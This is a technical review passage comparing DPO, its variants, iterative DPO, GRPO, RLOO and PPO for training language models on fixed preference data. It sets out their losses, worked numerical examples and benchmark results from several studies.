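Suppose raters compared only A and B. Their labels fix the ratio of B's probability to A's at 1.63 but contain no information about C, so the policies (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), (0.38, 0.62, 0) and (0.004, 0.006, 0.99) all have the same DPO loss. The labels don't determine a reward model's score for C either. Each possible score corresponds to a policy with this same loss, so the two methods have the same set of optima, as the theorem requires. The optimum a run reaches depends on how the network generalises. A reward model scores C from whatever C has in common with A and B. In DPO, C's probability changes as a side effect of updates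 to A and B, whereas PPO samples C and updates its probability using the reward model's score.

Too few labels per pair cause a different problem. Most datasets contain only one label for each pair, so no dissenting labels limit the gap between the two responses' rewards, and a sufficiently flexible model can always raise the likelihood by widening it. The two methods then have no finite optimum to share. This applies to reward models as much as to DPO, and in both cases people use a model whose training was stopped early. PPO then takes the stopped reward model's finite scores and applies a separate KL penalty, measured on the policy's own responses. DPO has no separate penalty, and *Beyond RLHF* points out that nothing in its loss directly limits the probability of responses outside the dataset. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO's implicit rewards grew towards infinity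 and even preferred responses ended up with almost no probability.

*Beyond RLHF* also gives a way to compare methods on limited data. It assumes that there is an ideal language model $\pi^*$, and that people prefer one response to another in proportion to the ideal model's probabilities raised to a power γ. For a method similar to DPO but without the reference policy in its loss, it proves that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

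$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of preference pairs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and the symbol ≲ hides a constant. Twice as many labels halve the bound. The factor $C_\Pi$ measures coverage: it is large when a policy can look accurate on the dataset's responses and still be badly wrong on those that the ideal model would produce. For a method that resembles RLHF, the error also shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, but the paper reports a better guarantee. That is a possible reason for RLHF to do better on the same labels, though weak evidence that it does, because these are upper limits on the error and they apply to the paper's own variants of the two methods.

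Swamy and colleagues tested their theorems on summarisation, with reward models and policies built from the same checkpoints and trained on the same labels. Training on newly sampled responses still beat training on the fixed pairs.

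## What can replace PPO when the preference data are fixed?

A team with fixed labels can drop individual parts of the PPO pipeline. DPO and its variants train on the existing pairs, with no reward model or new samples. Best-of-N sampling and iterative DPO keep the reward model and use it to score new responses, but don't use PPO. RLOO and GRPO are still reinforcement learning and remove only the value network.

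### One pass over the pairs

DPO runs on an ordinary supervised training program, but it needs unusual settings. Zephyr-β, the first popular model trained with DPO, came five months after the method's release in May 2023. Lambert attributes the delay to the search for suitable data and settings, particularly very low learning rates. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tried rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ for preference training, after supervised fine-tuning at 6 × 10⁻⁶. They also found that models fine-tuned on only 5–10% of a dataset of about 208,000 conversations before preference training reached at least 95% of the score they got with all of it.

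Most variants of DPO change one part of its loss. Write $h$ for the difference in log-ratios between the two responses:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

DPO's loss for a pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, which has no finite minimum when the pair has only one label.

**IPO** (identity preference optimization) addresses this by replacing the logistic loss with a squared one:

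$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

At β = 0.1, the target for $h$ is 5, and the loss rises if $h$ goes past it. When a fraction $p$ of raters prefer the first response, the loss on that pair is lowest at $h = (2p-1)/(2\beta)$. For the pair that 88% of raters judge the same way, this gives 3.8, compared with 20 for DPO.

The bound comes from a different choice of reward. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, write IPO's reward for a response as the probability that people would prefer it to one drawn from the reference policy. This probability lies between 0 and 1 and does not require the Bradley–Terry assumption. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO for noisy labels and for training with multiple passes over the data. Anyone copying a value of β should check the formula first, because Raheja and Pochhi (2026),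 in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, print a version whose target is twice as large.

**KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) doesn't need preference pairs. Each response is labeled good or bad on its own, and the loss averages over the two groups separately. The shape of the loss comes from prospect theory, a psychological theory of choice in which people weigh losses more than equal gains. Besides β, KTO has one weight for good responses and another for bad ones, as *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes. KTO suits a company whose users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A team that already has preference pairs can split them into good and bad responses, but then loses the information that a rater compared the two directly.

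**SimPO** (simple preference optimization) changes the score. It drops the reference policy, divides each response's log-probability by its length in tokens, and requires a margin γ:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

If a two-token answer and a forty-token answer both have an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, their totals are −1 and −20. Comparing the totals would heavily favour the short answer, but SimPO uses the averages and scores the two equally. Raheja and Pochhi describe this normalisation as a remedy for verbosity, the tendency of preference-trained models to write ever longer answers. SimPO also drops the reference policy, which saves the memory or precomputation that policy needs.

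**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimization) also has no reference policy, and it merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage:

$$L_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \lambda \log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

The first term is the supervised loss on the preferred response. The second term, weighted by λ, compares odds instead of probabilities. A probability of 0.8, for example, has odds of 4. The probabilities are per-token averages because the probability of a whole response is so small that its odds would almost equal it.

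Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO worked better when supervised fine-tuning was a separate first step. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ORPO in its original form, which combines fine-tuning and preference training. It won 14.8% of comparisons, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers. Supervised fine-tuning followed by training with ORPO's odds term alone raised this to 24.1%. DPO scored 23.4% starting from the same fine-tuned model.

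### The variants under equal tuning

Papers that propose a variant usually report that it beats DPO, but most of those differences disappear when every method gets the same hyperparameter search. Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods on static pairs, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise, meaning their losses depend on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise, meaning their losses raise the preferred response's score and lower the other's separately.

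| Method | Type | Summarisation win rate, 3B model (%) | ArenaHard win rate, 8B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

On summarisation, seven of the eight methods scored within 2.4 points of each other on a test of 500 posts. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, the confidence intervals are about two points either way, so SimPO's lead over DPO could be due to chance. The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is more convincing. At 8 billion parameters, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, which would have a 1 in 70 chance of happening if the grouping made no difference. The same split appeared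 with Mistral 7B. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that pointwise losses use the model's capacity on pairs it already ranks correctly. They did not test KTO.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with nineteen variants on grade-school mathematics problems, running each method five times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. No variant beat DPO by a statistically significant amount after correction for the number of tests. However, ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO and still failed the corrected test, so the experiment could not have detected smaller gains. The evidence is also limited because Li used default settings instead of tuning each method, and took the preference pairs from the model's own attempts at the problems, with no human raters.

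SimPO was the one significant outlier, scoring 11.5 points below DPO. Li ran it with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which requires the preferred response to be about 150 times more probable per token than the other to clear the margin. That may explain the poor result, although SimPO came first with the same settings at 7 billion parameters, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. The ranking of variants at one model size is therefore a poor guide to their ranking at another. Lambert thinks the choice of variant matters far less than the starting model and the data.

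Hu and colleagues prove a limit on every loss built on $h$, including DPO and IPO. Under mild assumptions, if training brings the policy closer to the ideal on prompts where the reference policy is weak, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on prompts where the reference was already perfect. At $h = 0$ the loss can almost always fall further, so the policy moves even where the reference was already perfect. PPO has the same problem, because the optimum of its objective also reweights the reference policy on every prompt where the reward varies.

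### When the preferred response loses probability

DPO's loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios, which can widen even when both log-ratios fall. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.30, the other response 0.30, and everything else 0.40, and training at β = 0.1 changes these to 0.15, 0.01 and 0.84. The preferred response has lost half its probability, but it is now fifteen times as probable as the other response, so the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.57. A policy with probabilities of 0.60, 0.04 and 0.36 would have the same loss and be much closer to what the raters wanted.

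In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement. During training, the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. Earlier researchers had noticed this and blamed limited model capacity, long responses or interference between examples. Razin and colleagues ruled out these explanations by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, averaged over ten runs.

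In that case, much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" had a worse result. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability.

A small example shows how this can happen. A language model scores each possible next word by the inner product of an internal vector and that word's stored vector, and a higher score makes the word more probable. Suppose the stored vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes", so that the first coordinate runs from negative to affirmative. To favour "No" over "Never", the gradient moves the internal vector along the difference between their stored vectors, which is (1, 0). A step of that size lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, and raises that of "Yes" by 1. The two negative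 words share most of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other leaves a direction that points towards agreement.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues trace displacement to similarity between the model's internal vectors. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of those vectors over the tokens of the preferred and dispreferred responses, their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

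$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

and pairs with high scores contribute most to the effect. It can damage safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, with refusals as preferred responses, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

The simplest repair adds a supervised term, $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, which rewards keeping the preferred response probable. In the refusal experiment, this worked less well than filtering out the pairs with high CHES scores before training. Cal-DPO instead adds two squared terms that pull the preferred response's log-ratio up towards $1/2\beta$ and the rejected response's down towards $-1/2\beta$. That makes it pointwise, and it scored 3.8 points below DPO on ArenaHard in the comparison above, so preventing displacement doesn't guarantee better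 answers. Switching to IPO doesn't solve the problem, because its loss depends on the same gap, and Razin and colleagues saw similar drops with it. Lambert notes that it is still not well known how much harm displacement does in ordinary training.

### Keeping the reward model without PPO

Some methods use a frozen reward model's scores more simply than PPO does. **Best-of-N** sampling, which doesn't train the policy, generates N responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and shows the user the highest-scoring one.

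In the three-response example from the previous section, the reference policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and C has the highest reward. Best-of-4 returns C if any of the four samples is C, which has probability $1 - 0.8^4$, or 0.59. It returns A only when all four samples are A, which happens 6% of the time. The KL-penalised optimum at β = 1 was 0.53 for C and 0.18 for A, so sampling four responses and scoring them shifts somewhat more probability from A to C than that optimum does. The drawback is that every answer requires N generations for as long as the model is in use.

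Fine-tuning on the best samples, also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, moves the extra sampling from deployment into training. The policy writes N responses to each training prompt, the reward model picks the best, and supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate it. If training were perfect, the new policy would produce in one attempt what best-of-N produced before. The team can repeat the procedure with the new policy, but nothing in it limits drift. In the example, a second round of best-of-4 is equivalent to best-of-16 and raises C to 97%. The method also discards the other samples, so the policy never learns directly what to avoid.

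**Iterative DPO** trains on low-scoring responses as well as high-scoring ones. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes the procedure, which starts by fitting a reward model to the human pairs and freezing it. In each round, the current policy writes several responses, eight in the paper's experiments, to each prompt in a batch. For the question about South Africa's president, the reward model might give 2.3 to a full answer naming Ramaphosa, −0.6 to one naming Zuma, and scores in between to the other six. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a new preference pair, and the other six are dropped. Ordinary DPO then runs on the new pairs from the whole batch, and the updated policy starts the next round on different prompts.

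No person labels anything after the start, so the dataset is still static. Generation happens in a few large batches, which use GPUs more efficiently than PPO does, and there is no value network. Online DPO shortens the cycle by having the policy sample new pairs and the scorer label them for every training batch. The samples are then never out of date, but each step includes generation, as in PPO.

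### Distilling the reward model into DPO

Zhang and colleagues wanted the gains of iterative DPO without the sampling. In their experiments, a reward model built from the same checkpoint as the policy, and fitted to the same pairs, estimated preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. Their method, DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimization), passes those estimates to the policy. It first trains a reward model on the pairs, then uses it to compute, for each pair, the probability $\hat p$ that people prefer the response the rater chose. DPO training then uses a softened label $t$ in place of a certain one:

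$$L_{\mathrm{DP3O}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,t \log p_\theta + (1-t)\log(1-p_\theta)\,\big], \qquad t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

Here $p_\theta = \sigma(\beta h)$ is the policy's implied probability for the same preference, and α sets how much weight the human label keeps. At α = 1 this is plain DPO. If the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 82% and α is 0.5, the target probability is 0.91, and training stops widening the gap between the two implicit rewards when it reaches 2.3. When α is below 1, every pair has a finite target gap, which is smaller for pairs whose label the reward model gives a lower probability.

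The main test used a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 4,700 training prompts from a public dialogue dataset. A larger reward model, instead of people, labeled the pairs and judged the results, which let Zhang and colleagues flip a known share of the labels. The win rates below are averaged over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's preferred responses.

| Method | Win rate, clean labels (%) | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training hours |
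|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

According to the paper's abstract, DP3O is comparable to iterative DPO with 42% less training time. On clean labels, it closes about half of the gap between plain and iterative DPO in win rate and about a third of the gap in true reward. That is a good improvement for 38 extra minutes, but DP3O still trails iterative DPO. Iterative DPO needed all its rounds to overtake plain DPO and was still slightly behind after two.

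The ranking of the methods changes when the labels are noisy. With 45% of the labels flipped, the reward model learns very little, and iterative DPO treats its predictions as certain labels in each round, so the policy ends far below its starting point. DP3O preserves the reward model's uncertainty along with its predictions, and stays slightly ahead of DPO. The results on larger models are less informative because Zhang and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper instead of running DPO themselves. In that comparison, DP3O beat DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points with Mistral 7B and by 1.1 with Llama-3-8B.

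### Reinforcement learning without a value network

Sampling several responses to the same prompt can supply the baseline that PPO gets from its value network. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples $k$ responses, scores them with the reward model, and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

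$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

Four responses with rewards of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5 get advantages of 1.33, 0, −0.67 and −0.67 under RLOO, and 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82 under GRPO. Apart from a constant factor, the methods differ only in that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This matters when the responses are nearly tied. With rewards of 1.02, 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99, RLOO's largest advantage shrinks to 0.03, while GRPO's is still 1.63. If differences that small are noise in the reward model, GRPO trains on them as strongly as on the larger differences in the first example.

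GRPO and RLOO both give every token of a response the same advantage, so neither can credit a single word the way the value network credited "Cyril" in the first section. They rely on many samples to average out the resulting error. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update, whereas RLOO normally uses the plain policy gradient.

Removing the value network cuts PPO's memory use from 36 bytes per policy parameter to 20, close to DPO's 18. Training still requires generating responses, and requires more generation if the team samples more responses per prompt.

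In Li's experiments with 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO with four samples per prompt solved 58.0% of the mathematics problems and DPO solved 49.1%, but GRPO took about six times as long as supervised fine-tuning. At half a billion parameters, GRPO was slightly worse than DPO. Small changes to GRPO's loss also had far larger effects than changes to DPO's. Computing the loss over whole responses instead of tokens lowered GRPO's score at 1.5 billion parameters from 58.0% to 39.6%, and another version scored only 5.2%. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, so these results provide little evidence about GRPO with a reward model learned from people's preferences.

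### What each method needs

The table assumes a static preference dataset, with a frozen reward model as the only judge of new responses.

| Method | Reward model | Fresh samples | Value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | no | no |
| IPO | no | no | no |
| KTO | no | no | no |
| SimPO | no | no | no |
| ORPO | no | no | no |
| DP3O | yes, to soften the existing labels | no | no |
| Best-of-N | yes | yes, every time the model is used | no |
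| Fine-tuning on the best samples | yes | yes, each round | no |
| Iterative DPO | yes | yes, each round | no |
| Online DPO | yes | yes, each batch | no |
| RLOO | yes | yes, several per prompt in each batch | no |
| GRPO | yes | yes, several per prompt in each batch | no |
| PPO | yes | yes, each batch | yes |

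## Which performs better when both are trained on the same preferences?

Direct comparisons of DPO and PPO disagree. In 2023, DPO matched or beat PPO. In two larger studies in 2024, PPO did better, by less than a point on general benchmarks and by far more on safety and programming. Those studies used Llama 2 and other models now several generations old. Several later experiments use a simpler online method instead of PPO.

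### The DPO paper's experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, summaries and dialogue. They compared it with PPO from the same starting model only on the first two tasks.

In the film-review experiment, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at the same distance from the reference policy. The experiment used a small model, GPT-2-large, but the comparison was fair to PPO. The researchers started with trlX, an open-source RLHF library, then normalised the rewards, tuned the settings further and ran PPO at four KL targets.

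The summarisation experiment used the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, trained on Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57%. Each method was run at its best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. β was hardly tuned for DPO.

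The four-point lead on Reddit posts is smaller than the effect of changing the judge's instructions. With a prompt that asked only which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 chose DPO's over PPO's 47% of the time, which puts PPO slightly ahead. With a prompt that also asked for concision, it chose DPO's 54% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did when given the first. That choice was reasonable, and the human raters support it, since they preferred DPO's summary in 58% of 272 responses in a head-to-head test. But it also determined which method came out ahead in GPT-4's judgments.

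The dialogue experiment has no usable PPO result. Rafailov and colleagues downloaded a PPO model that someone else had trained on the same dataset, and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The PPO model's failure probably reflects a bad run or a mismatched prompt format. They used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO matched or beat it.

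### A better-tuned PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO models led the academic benchmarks when ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO. They argued that DPO has a basic weakness and that academic PPO baselines were badly tuned.

Xu and colleagues base their theoretical argument on an example with three responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The only preference pair ranks the first response above the second. A policy that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss because it never produces the rejected response, yet it puts most of its probability on a response that nobody compared. PPO can't arrive at this policy, since the KL penalty for producing something the reference policy never produces is infinite. They conclude that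 every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss can't be found by PPO.

The second half of that conclusion depends on the third response having a reference probability of zero, but a real language model gives every response some probability. Suppose that probability were 0.0002 and β were 0.1. If the reward model scored the third response just one point above the first, the optimum of PPO's objective would favour the third over the first by about nine to one. A reward model fitted to a single pair could easily make such an error. The example therefore shows a risk in DPO, but it doesn't show that PPO avoids that risk.

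Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some of the responses missing from the dataset, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favoring them.

The gap was far larger on SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B to put safety first, starting either from a model fine-tuned on general instructions or from one that they had also fine-tuned on SafeRLHF's safe responses. Separate evaluation models scored the results:

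| Starting model | Safe responses, DPO (%) | Safe responses, PPO (%) | Helpfulness, DPO | Helpfulness, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 55.4 | 99.5 | −4.19 | 1.69 |
| Also fine-tuned on safe responses | 71.8 | 99.6 | −1.62 | 4.47 |

DPO did better when the starting model's outputs resembled the preference data, and it improved further with cleaner pairs. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised its safety rate to 80.8% and its helpfulness to 2.46. Also removing pairs in which both answers were safe raised the safety rate to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness to −2.86, because those pairs contained the labels that rewarded helpful answers.

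The paper's main results table for Llama 2 compares this last version of DPO with PPO trained from the general-instructions model. The two rows therefore differ in starting model and data as well as method, and they make DPO look safer than it was in either matched run above. Iterative DPO reached 99.9% safety after four rounds, but its helpfulness was only −2.96.

### How much the PPO settings mattered

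Xu and colleagues credit three changes for their strong PPO results: rescaling the advantages, using larger batches, and slowly updating the reference policy toward the trained one. They tested these by adding them one at a time on a dialogue dataset and two sets of programming problems. The programming columns show the share of problems solved within 5 attempts on APPS and within 1,000 on CodeContests.

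| Training | Dialogue reward | APPS, introductory (%) | CodeContests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6 | 12.0 |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 7.7 |
| + rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 | 15.4 |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference policy | 0.718 | 44.4 | 21.4 |

On dialogue, plain PPO achieved nearly all of the gain. On the introductory programming problems, it solved fewer than half as many as its starting model, and only the later changes put PPO ahead. A team that tried PPO on code once, with the first settings, would have concluded that it makes the model worse.

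The moving reference policy makes the comparison less even. It relaxes the KL penalty during training, so PPO no longer optimises the fixed objective from which DPO's loss is derived. DPO on the original pairs did not use a moving reference.

PPO did better than DPO in the dialogue test, but the size of its lead depended on the measure. The test used Llama 2 7B and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. On a reward model not used in training, PPO scored 0.718, iterative DPO 0.678 and DPO 0.611. Against the dataset's preferred answers, PPO won 57% of the time and DPO 55%.

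The programming results are the most dramatic but the least relevant to preference data, because no person compared any programs. In PPO training, the model generated its own programs and received a reward of 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. On CodeContests, with ten submissions allowed per problem, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved 22.4% of the test problems after PPO, up from 15.2% before. After DPO training on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the model solved none. It had begun to write meaningless fragments, which suggests that the run collapsed. The experiments varied the data and starting model for DPO but tuned the algorithm itself for PPO, so better DPO settings might have avoided the collapse.

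Iterative DPO is the fairer comparison with PPO here, because its newly sampled programs were labelled using the same tests. It solved 3.2% of the problems, well below the starting model. PPO's benefit grew with model size. On introductory APPS problems, it lowered the score by 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters, but raised it by 2.7 points at 13 billion and 5.8 points at 34 billion.

### The same labels on five datasets

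Ivison and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison of DPO and PPO. The DPO model, the PPO policy and the reward model all started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. DPO and PPO used the same preference pairs, and PPO took its prompts from those pairs. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs and averaged the scores over six categories covering eleven benchmarks. The starting model's average was 56.8.

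| Dataset | Source of the preferences | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | people | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | people | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | language models | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | language models | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored higher on all five datasets, by 0.7 points on average. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level, though five datasets is a small sample. On HH-RLHF, where Xu and colleagues had found PPO clearly better, the two methods scored almost the same.

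The choice of dataset made a much bigger difference than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. The best version of UltraFeedback raised instruction following by 8.6 points over the starting model and truthfulness by 12.7, though the paper's abstract reports these gains as up to 8%. A team with fixed labels can't switch datasets, but it may still gain more from cleaning its existing pairs than from changing the algorithm. The SafeRLHF results also suggest this.

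PPO could also benefit from a stronger reward model. When the 13-billion-parameter reward model was replaced with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs, the gain over the starting model from choosing the best of 16 responses rose from 5.8 points to 10.3. The PPO policy's average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of that came from grade-school mathematics, where accuracy went from 53% to 58%. Training the smaller reward model on more preference data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank answers, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the resulting policy's average fell to 61.6. The 70-billion-parameter model also brings in outside knowledge, so PPO's 1.8-point lead with it can't be attributed to the algorithm alone.

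PPO can also train on prompts that have no labels. With questions from the mathematics benchmark's own training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised accuracy from the starting model's 46% to 62%. This worked only when the prompts closely matched the test and the reward model was strong. With the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model, mathematics prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own prompts. A broader mix of mathematics, coding and general prompts slightly lowered the overall average.

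The researchers repeated part of the experiment with Llama 3 8B, using the same settings. DPO scored 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model 65.8. The paper's text says DPO performed better in this test, but both PPO scores are higher. Adding the mixed prompts cut PPO's average to 58.9, below the 61.3 of the model before preference training.

None of these figures adjusts for running time. PPO ran for about eight times as long as DPO, and the researchers did not give DPO the same amount of time to train a larger model or try more settings.

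### Comparisons since 2025

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still relies on 2024 studies when it describes PPO as competitive with DPO or stronger on difficult tasks. Newer experiments tend to compare training a policy on fixed responses with training it on fresh ones, which is a slightly different question.

The most careful of these comparisons is *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta. The study trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and GRPO, but used no PPO and no fixed human pairs. An existing reward model scored answers to real user requests, and a program checked answers to mathematics problems. Offline DPO trained on responses from the starting model throughout, while semi-online DPO refreshed the model that generates responses every few updates (ten in the row below).

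| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | ArenaHard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Every method used the same source of judgements, and even the offline pairs came from the model's own answers, but training on fresh responses still helped on all three benchmarks. GRPO and online DPO were about equal on mathematics, and each did better on one of the chat benchmarks, so these results give little evidence that a reinforcement learning loss beats the DPO loss when both train on fresh responses.

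The gains on chat need more caution than the gains on mathematics, because the reward model favours long answers and responses grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which version of each model to test, and AlpacaEval also corrects its scores for length, so length probably doesn't explain a 30-point gap. But online DPO on chat prompts alone also cut accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, a serious loss that the chat benchmarks don't show.

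Zhang and colleagues' setup was closer to training on a static preference dataset than Meta's was, because their reward model learned only from the labelled pairs. Iterative DPO beat offline DPO by nine points in their experiments, but it fell far behind when 45% of the labels were wrong. Fresh samples therefore help only if the reward model that scores them is good enough.

Li found that GRPO beat DPO by nine points on grade-school mathematics. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the same models all scored within 0.54 points of each other, and plain supervised fine-tuning scored highest. Li suggests that the choice of algorithm matters most where a strict answer format affects the score, so part of the nine-point lead may come from learning to format answers correctly.

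The base model can also change which method performs better. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares DPO on HH-RLHF with a "direct reward" baseline. After supervised fine-tuning, DPO won 82.0% of decided comparisons against the original Qwen model, and direct reward won 73.8%. With Gemma, DPO won 54.2% and direct reward won 75.9%. According to the paper, these comparisons with a common opponent don't rank the methods head to head, but a swing this large shows that a result on one model family may not carry over to another.

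*DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes another reward-model method, gives a useful standard for future tests. Methods that use a reward model should all use the same one, train on the same prompts and generate the same amount of text. By that standard, iterative DPO is a better comparison for PPO than offline DPO. In the work described above, only Xu and colleagues tested both iterative DPO and PPO, and they tuned PPO more thoroughly.

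The ranking from 2024 still partly holds. Methods that sample and score new responses usually beat DPO trained on fixed pairs, but recent results give no particular reason to choose PPO over the others.

### PPO's lead by type of task

The two sets of experiments by Ivison and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown. Positive numbers in the table mean PPO scored higher. The Llama 3 column uses UltraFeedback and a reward model the same size as the policy.

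| Category | 13B model, average of five datasets | 13B model, lowest to highest | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 | +0.5 to +6.6 | +0.3 |
| Safety | +2.3 | −0.7 to +12.1 | −0.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 | −1.0 to +5.4 | +0.8 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 | −1.1 to +1.6 | +5.6 |
| Factuality | −0.1 | −0.4 to +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 | −8.0 to +2.2 | −1.8 |

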